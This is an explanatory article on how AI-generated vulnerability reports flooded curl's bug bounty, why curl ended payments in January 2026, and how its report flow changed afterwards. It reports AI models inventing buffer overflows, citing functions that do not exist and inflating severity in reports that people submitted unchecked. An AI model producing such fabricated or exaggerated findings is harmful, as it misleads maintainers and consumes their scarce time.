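# Bug bounties and AI-generated vulnerability reports: why curl stopped paying, and what other programmes did

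## How bug bounties work and what a report costs each side

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of security flaws that the programme accepts as valid. Companies, governments and open-source projects run bounties because outsiders find flaws that the people who wrote the code missed. The reporter, meaning anyone who submits a report, may be a professional researcher or someone who has never opened the source code. A reporter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. The programme has to read every report, because it can't tell which ones are valid until someone has checked them.

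Since 2024, generative AI has let anyone produce a plausible vulnerability report in minutes at almost no cost, but checking one still takes skilled human time. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with roughly ten billion installations by its developers' estimate. It ended its bounty in January 2026 after the share of its reports that described real flaws fell sharply. Other programmes kept paying but required more proof or restricted who could report.

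Bug bounties date back to about 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its browser. Mozilla did the same in 2004 and Google in 2010. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which opened in the early 2010s, turned bounties into a service that any organisation could buy. Governments have run them too. More than 500 researchers took part in a US Department of Homeland Security bounty between December 2021 and February 2023. curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019.

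### One report, from discovery to payment

In December 2025 a HackerOne user called anonymous237 found that curl could send a bearer token, a login credential that works for whoever holds it, to the wrong server. If a program used curl to send such a token to a web server, and that server redirected the request to a mail server, for example, curl might pass the token on to the new host. Few users were at risk. The public advisory on the flaw, curl's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), describes the necessary settings as a highly unusual combination.

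The reporter filed the finding privately on December 9. Attackers could have learned of the flaw from a public report before users had a fix. The next step was triage, which means reading the report, reproducing the problem and judging whether it is real. Under curl's disclosure policy, someone on the security team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates the claims, then either accepts the report or explains why it rejected it. This goes faster with a proof of concept, which is code or a list of steps that makes the claimed flaw happen on the reader's own machine. The curl team took a median of 36 hours to decide that a report described a real security problem, according to a tally that Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, published about five and a half years into the bounty.

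The team then rated the flaw Low on curl's four-level severity scale, which runs from Low to Critical. Ratings cause arguments, partly because the reward depends on them. At the time of Stenberg's tally, a Low earned about 500 USD, a Medium 2,500 and a High almost 5,000, and reporters usually thought their flaw was several degrees worse than the team did.

Stenberg wrote the fix himself. The flaw also received a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, which also credits the finder. By the CVE Program's count, curl is one of more than 400 organisations in 40 countries that can issue these identifiers. On December 30 the team warned the people who package curl for operating systems, and on January 7, 2026, 29 days after the report, it released the corrected version and the advisory. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-14524* (2026) records an award of 505 USD.

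Serious flaws are fixed faster and earn larger rewards. Jay Satiro reported a High-severity memory error on September 30, 2023, and curl released the fix on October 11, according to its *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). Satiro received 4,660 USD, the largest curl award up to then, as Stenberg noted in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund that paid for the rewards, gave the curl project a fifth of each payout, in this case 1,165 USD.

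### The bounty, the channel and the platform

A bounty is only the offer of money, so a project can end it and still accept security reports. The private route anonymous237 used to reach the curl team is a disclosure channel, which works with or without payment. HackerOne is a platform, a company that hosts programmes and handles incoming reports and payments for them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a shared reporting platform for federal civilian agencies. Its bounty fact sheet describes bounties as an optional feature that its directive on disclosure policies does not require (CISA, 2024). An agency that wants to offer a bounty sets the amounts and supplies the money, and the platform passes the payment on.

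curl now has a channel and a platform but no bounty. It takes reports of serious flaws privately through HackerOne and asks reporters to post Low and Medium ones publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. To prevent misunderstandings the project has even set a "Bug-Bounty" field to false in the file where websites list their security contacts, as Stenberg (2026) mentioned in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

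Platforms also score reporters. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Report States*, a reporter gains 7 reputation points when a programme resolves a report, loses 5 when it closes one as "not applicable" and loses 10 for spam. An "informative" report, which is accurate but needs no action, leaves reputation unchanged. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines signal as average reputation per report. It runs from -10 to 7, and programmes can use it to decide who may submit. Someone with five resolved reports and five "not applicable" ones has gained 35 points and lost 25, for a signal of 1.0. That is the minimum in Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), so the rule roughly requires reporters to be right half the time. However, HackerOne computes signal only after more than three closed reports, and someone with a low score can open a new account.

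### The sums on each side

A reporter who cares only about the payoff submits when

p × B + r > c

Here p is the chance that the programme accepts the report, B is the reward, r is the value the reporter expects from credit, and c is what the reporter spends to produce the report, mostly time.

Credit matters to people who report bugs. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), a study of bounty platforms, cites a 2019 HackerOne survey in which about 40% of respondents took part in bounty programmes to learn and build a career, compared with 14% for the money and 13% for fun. According to the study, the sample was not representative. Still, a few people who found real flaws in curl declined the reward.

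The receiver's sum is shorter. If a report takes h hours to triage, then N reports take N × h hours and yield N × p real flaws. Triage per confirmed flaw is therefore

h ÷ p

In this formula, p is the confirmed rate, the share of all submitted reports that are real vulnerabilities. An individual reporter's rate may be much higher or lower. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, reach the same form by dividing the cost of generating and validating reports by the number that prove genuine. In their example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser's code, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so somebody had to read about five reports for each real flaw.

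curl's published totals allow a fuller calculation. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) Stenberg gave 87 confirmed flaws and a little over 100,000 USD in rewards for the whole life of the programme, or roughly 1,150 USD per flaw. He put the confirmed rate above 15% in earlier years and below 5% from 2025. The hours in the table are an assumption: three person-hours per report.

| | At a 15% confirmed rate | At a 5% confirmed rate |
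|---|---|---|
| Reports read per confirmed flaw | about 7 | 20 |
| Expected reward per submission | 172 USD | 57 USD |
| Triage per confirmed flaw (assuming 3 hours a report) | 20 hours | 60 hours |

The 172 USD figure is close to the average from Stenberg's earlier tally, 177 USD per report (84,260 USD over 477 reports). Three hours is probably a low estimate for a report that needs real study. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total.

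At 100 USD an hour, the bottom of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assume for expert validators, 60 hours cost 6,000 USD, about five times the bounty. In an open-source project, this work is often done by maintainers, the people who look after the code. Many of them are unpaid, and the cost of their time never appears in the accounts.

The workload depends on h, the time each bad report takes, as well as on the confirmed rate. In its first year the curl bounty drew 112 reports, of which 6 were real. That is 5.4%, hardly better than in 2025, but Stenberg was content because the team could dismiss around 80% of the reports at a glance as outside the rules. Suppose a bad report takes five minutes to reject. At a 5% rate there are 19 bad reports for every good one, so rejecting them takes about an hour and a half. If each takes three hours, the same 19 take 57 hours. Stenberg had noted this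 danger in his earlier tally: "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets."

AI made bad reports more convincing and also lowered c, the reporter's cost of producing one. According to Bugcrowd, before language models a convincing report required its writer to understand the code, reproduce the problem, build a proof of concept and explain the impact. Suppose a reporter values an hour at 30 USD (again an assumption) and ignores credit. A day's work costs 240 USD, so with a reward of 1,150 USD the report is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 21%. Ten minutes of prompting cost 5 USD, which lowers the break-even chance to 0.4%, or about one in 230. Hunches too weak to justify a day's work are now worth submitting. This remains true if the confirmed rate falls from 15% to 5%, because 5% is still well above the break-even chance.

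When a report took a day of work, the reporter usually knew by the end whether the bug was real. Reporters can now write a report without checking the bug, and they have little reason to check it. Say a model has produced a candidate flaw and four hours of testing would settle whether it exists. A false candidate earns nothing whether the reporter discards it or the programme rejects it, so testing takes four hours of the reporter's time and mostly saves the programme's. Testing does help the reporter somewhat, since a working proof of concept makes a true report easier to accept. Established reporters also have a signal to protect, but someone with a new account has almost nothing to lose.

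AI-assisted reports are not necessarily bad. Nearly 20% of the Firefox reports were confirmed, a higher rate than curl's in its good years. The calculations describe someone who can send a report without caring whether it is true.

Removing the reward takes more expected income from careful reporters than from careless ones. A reporter whose reports succeed 80% of the time loses 920 USD per report. Someone who prompts an AI for speculative reports with a 1% chance of success loses only 11.50 USD per report, but that money may have been their only reason to submit them.

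### Four kinds of worthless report

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for AI-generated reports that read plausibly but that nobody checked and that are wrong or worthless. The label is too broad for decisions about money, which depend a good deal on what the sender believed.

Some reports are fabricated. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), a qualitative study of how AI contributions affect open-source projects, quotes an account of AI-generated screenshots showing a user interface that did not exist. Money can clearly motivate this, since a fabricated flaw earns as much as a real one if the project accepts it. Credit is another possible motive. The same study describes people using AI to build up a visible record of contributions, and a project can still give credit after it stops paying.

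Reports that the sender never checked are far more common. Bugcrowd's staff coined the word "sloptimism" for reports that people generate quickly and send hopefully, trusting the model over the evidence. The reward encourages such reports, as the arithmetic above predicts. Even before chatbots, people sent curl raw output from automated scanners, and Stenberg was not surprised that a promise of money attracted people hoping to get lucky.

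Other senders sincerely believe they have found a serious vulnerability, because a model generated a fluent, detailed description of one and they lack the skill to see that it is wrong. Stenberg thought in 2025 that many of curl's reporters believed they were helping, so he doubted that dropping the reward would completely stop the bad reports. Money may attract such people to a project, but their false belief comes from the model's output, and removing the reward does not correct it.

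Inflated reports exaggerate the severity of real bugs. Of the 477 reports in Stenberg's tally, 92 described genuine bugs that had no security consequences. Such a bug may well deserve a fix, but it has no value as a vulnerability report. Tying rewards to severity encourages exaggeration. On curl's old scale, a reporter who got a flaw raised from Low to Medium earned five times as much. Credit is another incentive, since a severe CVE looks better on a CV than a minor one. Some people also exaggerate unintentionally because they do not know how the software is used.

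A report is made in bad faith if its sender knows the claim is false or exaggerated, or doesn't care whether it is. This includes invented vulnerabilities, unchecked submissions and deliberate exaggeration, but not sincere mistakes. However, reviewers have only the text of the report from which to judge what the sender knew or intended.

A report that curl rejected in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a submission by reading it. Soon after the advisory on the bearer token leak came out, a HackerOne user called andrewml (2026) submitted a report on the same part of the code. andrewml disclosed that an AI agent had helped with the research and writing, and said that a human had verified the flaw and run the proof of concept. The report included a fake server, a test program, an analysis of the code and a suggested fix. curl closed it as "not applicable". The scenario closely resembles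 the one in the advisory, and the report gives no curl version, so the test may have shown only the leak that curl had just fixed, or it may not have worked at all. A reviewer can't tell from the text whether the report was an honest misunderstanding or a careless submission, and has to compile and run the test program to find out.

Broader evidence suggests that presentation has become a weak guide to whether a report is valid. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports, most of them not about security, from 101 open-source projects. Half of the reports with AI involvement were highly complete, compared with a third of the others, and a gap of almost 9 percentage points remained among reports from the same project and quarter. Yet maintainers confirmed the two groups at about the same rate. The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when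 the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, but using AI to write the report made no detectable difference. In a small sample, however, maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproduction material, compared with 5.1% of the rest. Complete reports were still more likely to be valid across the whole dataset, but completeness is now weaker evidence that the sender did the work.

Using a model to read reports did not solve the problem in 2025. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, gave GPT-5 the text of published HackerOne reports and asked it to sort valid from invalid. It recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Newer models may do better, particularly if they can run the code. Among closely similar reports with different outcomes, human reviewers tended to favour the reporter with the higher reputation. That is an understandable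 shortcut when the reporter's signal score is on the screen and testing would take an hour, but it works against newcomers who have found a real vulnerability.

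## curl's bounty and the decision to end it, 2019 to January 2026

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne on April 22, 2019, after earlier attempts had gone badly. One had closed a few months after it began, and the Internet Bug Bounty, in its original form, had paid small sums for only two or three curl flaws. Stenberg (2019), in *curl + hackerone = TRUE*, explained why the project wanted to pay at all. It was competing with other projects for researchers' time, and a reward would make people less likely to give up before they found anything.

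curl advertised rewards of up to 500 USD for a flaw rated Low, rising to up to 2,000 USD for one rated Critical. The rewards covered only released versions, so someone who found a flaw in unreleased code could gain by waiting to report it until curl released the code. Stenberg recognised this and decided to trust people. He also considered paying those who wrote the fixes, but the project didn't have the money.

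The launch announcement listed the Internet Bug Bounty among the expected sources of funds, but for more than two years the money came from donations to curl itself. When curl joined a relaunched version of the fund in September 2021, Stenberg said the bounty had paid out almost 17,000 USD so far, all from the project's own sponsors. A well-known company had also promised to contribute whenever a flaw affected its products, but never did. HackerOne's page for curl still showed only 16,300 USD in payouts when The Stack looked at it in early 2026, probably because the later awards went through the fund. Once the fund was paying, the bounty brought in a little money for curl through the project's one-fifth share, but it took up the project's time.

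### The first six years in numbers

Nineteen reports came in during the first month. Several said that anyone could edit curl's wiki, which was meant to be editable, and others said that a stranger could forge email from curl's domain. The first report of a real flaw arrived within two days. Wenchao Li earned 150 USD for finding it, and a user called l00p3r earned 200 USD for another flaw reported soon after.

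*curl's bug bounty one year in* (Stenberg, 2020) reported 1,400 USD in rewards for six real flaws and a sharp drop in submissions since the opening rush. Stenberg published the running totals again in January 2024 (*The I in LLM stands for intelligence*), autumn 2024 (*curl bug-bounty stats*) and April 2025 (*Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, posted as bagder). Subtracting each set of totals from the next gives the confirmed rate for the period between them.

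| Count published | Reports so far | Confirmed so far | Confirmed rate since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5% |
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 19% |
| Autumn 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15% |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 12% |

Stenberg's "somewhere north of 15%" for the earlier years thus averages one poor year with almost four good ones, in which nearly one report in five was real. The later decline is based on few reports. Five of the last 43 in the table were real, and if two more had been, the rate would have stayed above 15%. In autumn 2024 Stenberg still called the bounty an "absolute and undisputed success", and it's hard to disagree given the figures he had then.

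The problem became apparent in 2025. In April, the curl team had gone 90 days without receiving a vulnerability report that it later confirmed. By early July, about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be vulnerabilities, and in January 2026 Stenberg put the rate from 2025 onwards below 5%.

### Two AI-written reports taken apart

Stenberg first complained publicly about AI-written reports in the January 2024 post, when they were still a curiosity. In October 2023, the day before curl published the details of the High-severity memory error that Jay Satiro had found, a HackerOne user wrongly warned that the code changes for it had leaked. The report combined details from older, already public flaws into a new story. Its sender mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the team closed the report without much work.

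A report that arrived on the morning of December 28, 2023 took longer. It described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which may let an attacker crash the program or take it over. The sender rated its severity 8.6 out of 10 and pointed to a call to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it will fit.

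The code did call strcpy, which is dangerous if nothing limits the length of the text, but Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) found robust length checks around the call. Text too long for the buffer is never copied.

The report looked credible. It was in good English and proposed a fix, and the sender's account had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times in nineteen minutes, couldn't find the overflow, and asked where it was. The answers contained more inventions, and a reader of his post noticed that one began "Certainly! Let me elaborate". He asked again several times and closed the report that afternoon as "not applicable". He didn't count the hours, but the report occupied him on and off for much of a day, and somebody may have produced it in minutes.

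The report also could not have earned a bounty, because curl still classed its WebSocket code as experimental and the bounty did not cover experimental code. The sender either had not read the rules or was not seeking money.

By May 2025 such reports came with what looked like a proof of concept. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory, and perhaps run its own code on the user's machine, by making streams of data depend on one another in a circle. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers and web servers use. To reproduce the attack, the reader had to download aioquic, a Python implementation of HTTP/3, and apply a patch that would turn it into the malicious server.

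According to Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting "AI slop" vulnerabilities*, the report's patch did not fit current versions of aioquic. When the curl team asked about this, the sender explained what a cyclic dependency is, which the team had not asked, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch, but did not supply a new one. The report also cited functions that do not exist in the underlying libraries and gave advice on securing programs other than curl. The team closed the report and made it public on May 4, the date Purdy gives for the report itself, so refuting it probably took hours rather than days.

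Reviewers could at least test a broken patch. With the WebSocket report, Stenberg had to read the code to satisfy himself that it contained no overflow anywhere, and such a search has no obvious stopping point.

### Bans and public ridicule

The HTTP/3 report was one of four obviously AI-generated reports in a week, and Stenberg lost patience. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), he announced that anyone reporting a flaw in curl would have to say whether they had used AI to find it or write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood what they had reported. The team would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. He said curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. Later that month, according to The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025), curl was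 requiring reporters to disclose their use of AI and verify their findings meticulously.

Stenberg told Purdy that he could often spot these reports by their politeness, perfect English and tidy bullet points, because no human writes a first message that way. One sender had accidentally pasted in the prompt, which ended "and make it sound alarming". HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice replied that the platform treated reports of hallucinated vulnerabilities as spam. He also said that AI was raising the quality of reports overall, particularly from people whose first language was not English.

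In early 2024 Stenberg wished for a way to ban people on HackerOne, then discovered that one existed. By July 2025 he was calling it toothless, because a banned user could open a new account the next week.

The project also tried to shame people who submitted slop reports by publishing the reports and keeping a list of them. In its notice to reporters, it warned, "We will ban you and ridicule you in public" (quoted in Tsai, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*). In August 2025, Stenberg gave a conference keynote on the subject to a packed hall in Bonn (*AI slop attacks on the curl project*, 2025).

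None of this visibly slowed the flow of reports. The team had labelled 11 reports as AI slop by April 2025. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, bagder's public list, had 21 entries in mid-July and 36 in the version last updated on November 23. Five of the 36 titles name strcpy, the function from the WebSocket report, which suggests that the earlier embarrassments had changed little about what the models produced or what people submitted. The list might have grown faster without the threats, but threats can only deter people who see them before submitting, and most of the senders had probably never read anything about curl's policy.

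### July and August 2025: weighing the options

On July 14, 2025, Stenberg asked in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) whether curl should stop paying for vulnerability reports. The project had averaged about two submissions a week that year. About 20% of them were AI slop, and about 5% were real vulnerabilities.

At two a week, curl received a little over 50 reports in the first half of 2025. About ten were recognisable AI slop and two or three were vulnerabilities. Close to 40 were neither, so roughly four in five invalid reports were not identifiably AI-written. Some of these will have described ordinary bugs with no security consequences, as almost a fifth of all reports had done up to autumn 2024. Stenberg called the rest "human slop" and suspected that AI had been used in a good many of them. He may well have been right, but the team could apply its ban on AI slop only to reports it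 recognised as such. Filtering out all the obvious AI slop would have removed a fifth of the reports and raised the share confirmed as vulnerabilities from 5% to about 6%.

The post also said that curl's security team had seven members, three or four of whom dealt with each report. The team had received eight reports in the previous week, which at 1.5 to 12 person-hours each took 12 to 96 person-hours in total. Stenberg works on curl full time and could spare three hours, but several of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project. One long, wrong report could use up all their curl time for that week.

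He considered several remedies without much enthusiasm for any. He thought HackerOne should offer better controls, but couldn't say exactly which. Charging a refundable fee to submit a report seemed to him hostile for an open project. Dropping the reward would put off people who ran random AI queries in the hope of income, but also some highly skilled professionals, and he wondered whether that was "a hit we can/must take".

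By his own figures, 27 people had shared 69 awards up to autumn 2024. Five of them had earned 58,480 of the 84,260 USD, or 69%, including Harry Sintonen, who had 25 awards worth 29,620 USD. With the finds so concentrated, curl could miss more real flaws by losing two or three of these researchers than by losing every casual reporter. He could not tell from the figures whether they would keep looking without pay.

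Patrick Monnerat, who had earned 7,300 USD from the bounty, suggested on curl's mailing list that the project leave HackerOne because it advertised the rewards too much. Stenberg (2025), in *Re: rethink the bug-bounty?*, replied that the team had agreed to wait and watch for a few months, but that the bounty had possibly served its purpose.

Four weeks later he had seen no improvement. In *A future off HackerOne?*, Stenberg (2025) proposed that curl first move its reporting to GitHub, around September, hoping that bans worked better there. If that wasn't enough, it would drop the reward, at least for a while, to see whether the money made a difference, though he wrote, "I suspect that it won't change things much." If the reports still kept coming, curl might ask reporters to sign a contract or pay a deposit.

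This order was sensible because each step would have tested one explanation. curl instead stayed on HackerOne through the autumn, then left the platform and ended the reward at the same time, which made it harder to learn which change had mattered.

### The AI findings that curl wanted

On August 11, 2025, the day before Stenberg sent that plan, curl received a report from the team behind Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding unknown vulnerabilities. The flaw was real, and curl later published it as CVE-2025-9086. The report was the first accurate one curl had received that seemed to have come from AI, although Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that he could not say how much of the work people had done, and that dealing with the reporters "felt very human".

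In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a researcher the team didn't know, reported a flaw in curl's support for Kerberos logins over FTP, a file-transfer protocol. The flaw was real, and it didn't get a CVE only because the feature was so broken in other ways that nobody could reach the vulnerable code. curl removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 other suspected problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. On September 23 Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI analysis tools, reported another vulnerability, which the team confirmed. Both men sent more lists, bringing the total to over 400 suspected issues.

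The AI analysers found problems that curl's older tools had missed, though the project already ran half a dozen of those tools and dealt with every warning. Part of the reason is that a traditional analyser usually needs a finished build of the program, and people can build curl with countless combinations of options and libraries. The AI tools read all of the source code without building it. They also seemed to check the code against the rules of the protocols. In telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, a byte with the value 255 marks the start of a command, so a program has to double that byte when it occurs in ordinary data. The tools found that curl copied values supplied by the user into its telnet messages without doing this. They also found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

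About 50 of the 200-odd items on Rogers's first list, or roughly a quarter, led to bug fixes. The bounty's hit rate was no worse, as about 35% of its reports up to autumn 2024 had described either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. But the lists took much less time to review. Stenberg and a colleague, Stefan Eissing, did most of the work on the first one, which took them a couple of days. If each spent two ten-hour days on it, that is about 12 minutes per item, compared with 1.5 to 12 person-hours for a bounty report.

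The published examples suggest why. They name the file and usually the lines, and state in a sentence or two what the code does wrong. Rogers and Fort presented them as suspected problems, which the team could dismiss, and many were too minor to act on. A bounty report arrives as a security emergency with a severity rating, so the team has to drop other work to disprove it.

Stenberg said in May that AI had not produced a single valid report, but this was out of date within about three months. By January 2026 he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report that Tsai quoted. His decision to end the bounty did not rule out using AI to find bugs.

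### January 2026

By January 16, 2026, curl had received twenty reports that year, more than one a day, compared with about two a week in the first half of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, told his mailing list that seven of them had arrived within sixteen hours. Some of the seven described genuine bugs and took a good while to handle, but none was a vulnerability. On January 14, he had submitted the change that would remove the bounty from curl's documentation. He wrote that its main goal was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

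In the same message, Stenberg described a long conversation with someone whose AI-generated report he had mocked on Mastodon, a social network. The person told him that he had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, because he knew only the person's alias, not their name or even which continent they lived on, and he had mocked so many reports that his readers could not tell which sender he meant. But the exchange reminded him that the senders are often ordinary people who were misled by AI tools and might learn from it. This one could have been a teenager who made a single mistake. He decided to show some restraint, but still believed he had a right to make fun of people who report things they don't understand and can't reproduce.

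Direct evidence of why people send such reports is rare, and this evidence is thin. It concerns one person, whose side we have only from the man who ridiculed them, and he did not say why they had sent the report. But someone who fears for their professional reputation sounds more like a beginner hoping to build a career than a fraudster after 500 USD. Ridicule hurts people who care what the profession thinks of them but hardly affects someone who goes through one account after another. For many of those it hurts, a polite explanation might have been enough. The sender who told a model to "make it sound alarming" was exaggerating deliberately, but nobody knows what proportion of senders did.

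On January 26 Stenberg explained the decision in full in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The reward would end on January 31, whatever the severity of the flaw. Reporters should use GitHub's private reporting feature or send an email, and the team would continue to ban and ridicule people who sent slop. According to the draft of the new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl would also not help researchers get rewards for its flaws from anyone else.

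### Three reasons, and how well they hold up

Stenberg gave three reasons for the decision. The amount of AI slop had risen sharply. Reports that were not obvious slop had also become worse, presumably because AI had misled those reporters too, though they hid it better. And many reporters seemed more interested in finding fault with curl than in helping it. They would argue at length that their finding was critical but would not write a fix or work with the team over time.

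The complaint about slop is the best documented, through the public list and the published reports. But by the 2025 figures, the decline in the other reports was at least as important, because they far outnumbered the slop. Stenberg was guessing at the cause of that decline. He offered another possible explanation, that researchers had found the easiest bugs in the first five years, so even good reporters would now find less.

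His totals are evidence against that. curl's total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 78 in April 2025 to 87 in late January 2026, or about one a month, which was also the average up to autumn 2024. AI tools now found some of them. The share of reports that were confirmed fell mainly because there were many more reports that weren't.

Stenberg presented the unwillingness to help as a feeling he had started to get, and it may be accurate. It is also roughly what curl had been paying for, because the bounty offered more money for a higher severity and nothing for a patch. A researcher who argued for a higher rating and then moved on to the next target was responding to the offer as written. Ending the reward addresses this problem more directly than the other two.

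The phrase "in bad faith" in the policy text is harder to reconcile with what Stenberg wrote elsewhere. In July he thought a lot of the reporters believed they were helping, and ten days before the January announcement he called them misled. The argument for ending the bounty holds even if the reporters were honest, because an honest person's wrong report takes up just as much of the team's time. But honest reporters have less reason than dishonest ones to stop once the bounty ends.

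One user on Mastodon told Stenberg that ending the bounty would not stop the slop. "Nothing can stop it", he replied, according to heise online's *curl*, but removing a strong incentive might slow it down. The user had a point, since reports remained as easy to produce as ever. HackerOne's figures, which Stenberg published alongside the decision, gave another reason to doubt that the change would help, because comparable open-source projects that also paid bounties had seen no similar surge.

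Michiel Prins, another of HackerOne's co-founders, told The Stack that programmes had ways to reduce AI-generated reports without abolishing the reward. He conceded that open-source projects would find them harder to use because of their open principles and limited resources. Stenberg thought the reputation system and the settings HackerOne offered had not been enough. He had also rejected an entrance fee for now, because it would require too much administration and be a barrier to some people with real findings.

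He had worried about skilled reporters in July, but he was now closer to optimism. He believed that the best of them would still tell curl when they found a vulnerability, though he had put it less firmly in the message to his mailing list, writing "We believe, hope really". The bounty had used other people's money to pay for reports of roughly one real flaw a month, and he was betting that most such flaws would still be reported without it. If the flood of reports continued, the project would decide then what to do, and he did not rule out bringing the reward back.

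## What happened to curl's reports after the money was removed

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and on February 1 began taking security reports through GitHub. The early signs were contradictory. On February 4 Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference", as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Eight days later fewer reports were coming in, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, didn't yet trust the drop. The move to GitHub might explain it, and some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. So had a report of a real flaw that had been in the code for over two decades.

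The GitHub arrangement lasted a month. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake and listed fifteen faults in GitHub's private reporting tool. GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team and offered no way to switch this off, so details of an unfixed flaw could leak from any mail server that handled the message. Team members could not label a report as slop, discuss it out of the reporter's sight or enter curl's own CVE number. They also couldn't publish the reports they rejected. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes every report after dealing with it, valid or not, and its public list of slop depended on this practice.

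From March 1 curl took reports through HackerOne again, still without rewards. Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially" since the bounty ended. He wondered whether the people who sent slop had just not found the new address yet, in which case returning to HackerOne might bring them back.

### A flood of better reports

Reports increased again in March, but few were slop. On April 3 Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the slop had given way to a "plain security report tsunami", which was taking him hours a day. By mid-April curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

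A few days later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 to 16% were confirmed, a rate at least as high as in 2024. More of the remaining reports described genuine bugs. He thought almost every reporter now used AI, judging by the wording and the number of detailed duplicates, which people could not have written so easily on their own.

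In the first half of January, the bounty's last month, curl received 20 reports in 16 days, or roughly one every 20 hours. By April the volume had returned to that level, and the share of reports confirmed was at least three times that of 2025.

The number of reports kept rising. On May 14, a public holiday, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier, Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By the end of May the average was more than one a day, or four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on the queue and said his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. Twelve confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release. That release, in late June, fixed 18, a record for curl, as Stenberg (2026) recorded in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*.

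### The July closure

curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. From July 1 to August 3, in what Stenberg called the "summer of bliss", the team closed its form on HackerOne and ignored reports sent by email. Companies with paid support contracts still got help. Everyone else would have to wait, even in an emergency.

Only one person tried to get around the closure, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the message. Someone had warned him that the CVE Program requires organisations that issue their own identifiers to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He took the risk, and no such case arose. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers caught up on other people's code contributions, filled gaps in the documentation and took holidays.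 No company was worried enough by the closure to buy a support contract.

The team feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once in August. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* that the first came 30 minutes after the form reopened, but only seven arrived that week, one of which described a real flaw of Low severity. The following week was also quiet, apart from one slop report. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, the reporter's AI had grossly misled him, and the team banned him.

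At the April rate, people would have sent about 40 reports during the closure. Most of them evidently did not save their findings for August. People who scan projects with AI tools are more likely to have switched to one that was accepting reports than to have been on holiday, since reports barely slowed in July at the other projects where Stenberg is on the security team. Someone who found a flaw in an afternoon has put little work into it and may not come back a month later to report it.

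This is one month in one project, but the closure reduced the number of reports at least as sharply as ending the reward had, and the effect lasted for a couple of weeks after the closure ended. The closure presumably kept out good reports along with bad ones. Stenberg said in August that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, though he would be surprised if they had.

### Autumn: 24 flaws in one release

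On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the first High-severity flaw in curl since October 2023. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl keep using memory it had released, then fill that memory with its own data. In the worst case, this let the server run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg thought a crash much more likely, because a successful attack needed several unusual conditions at once. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

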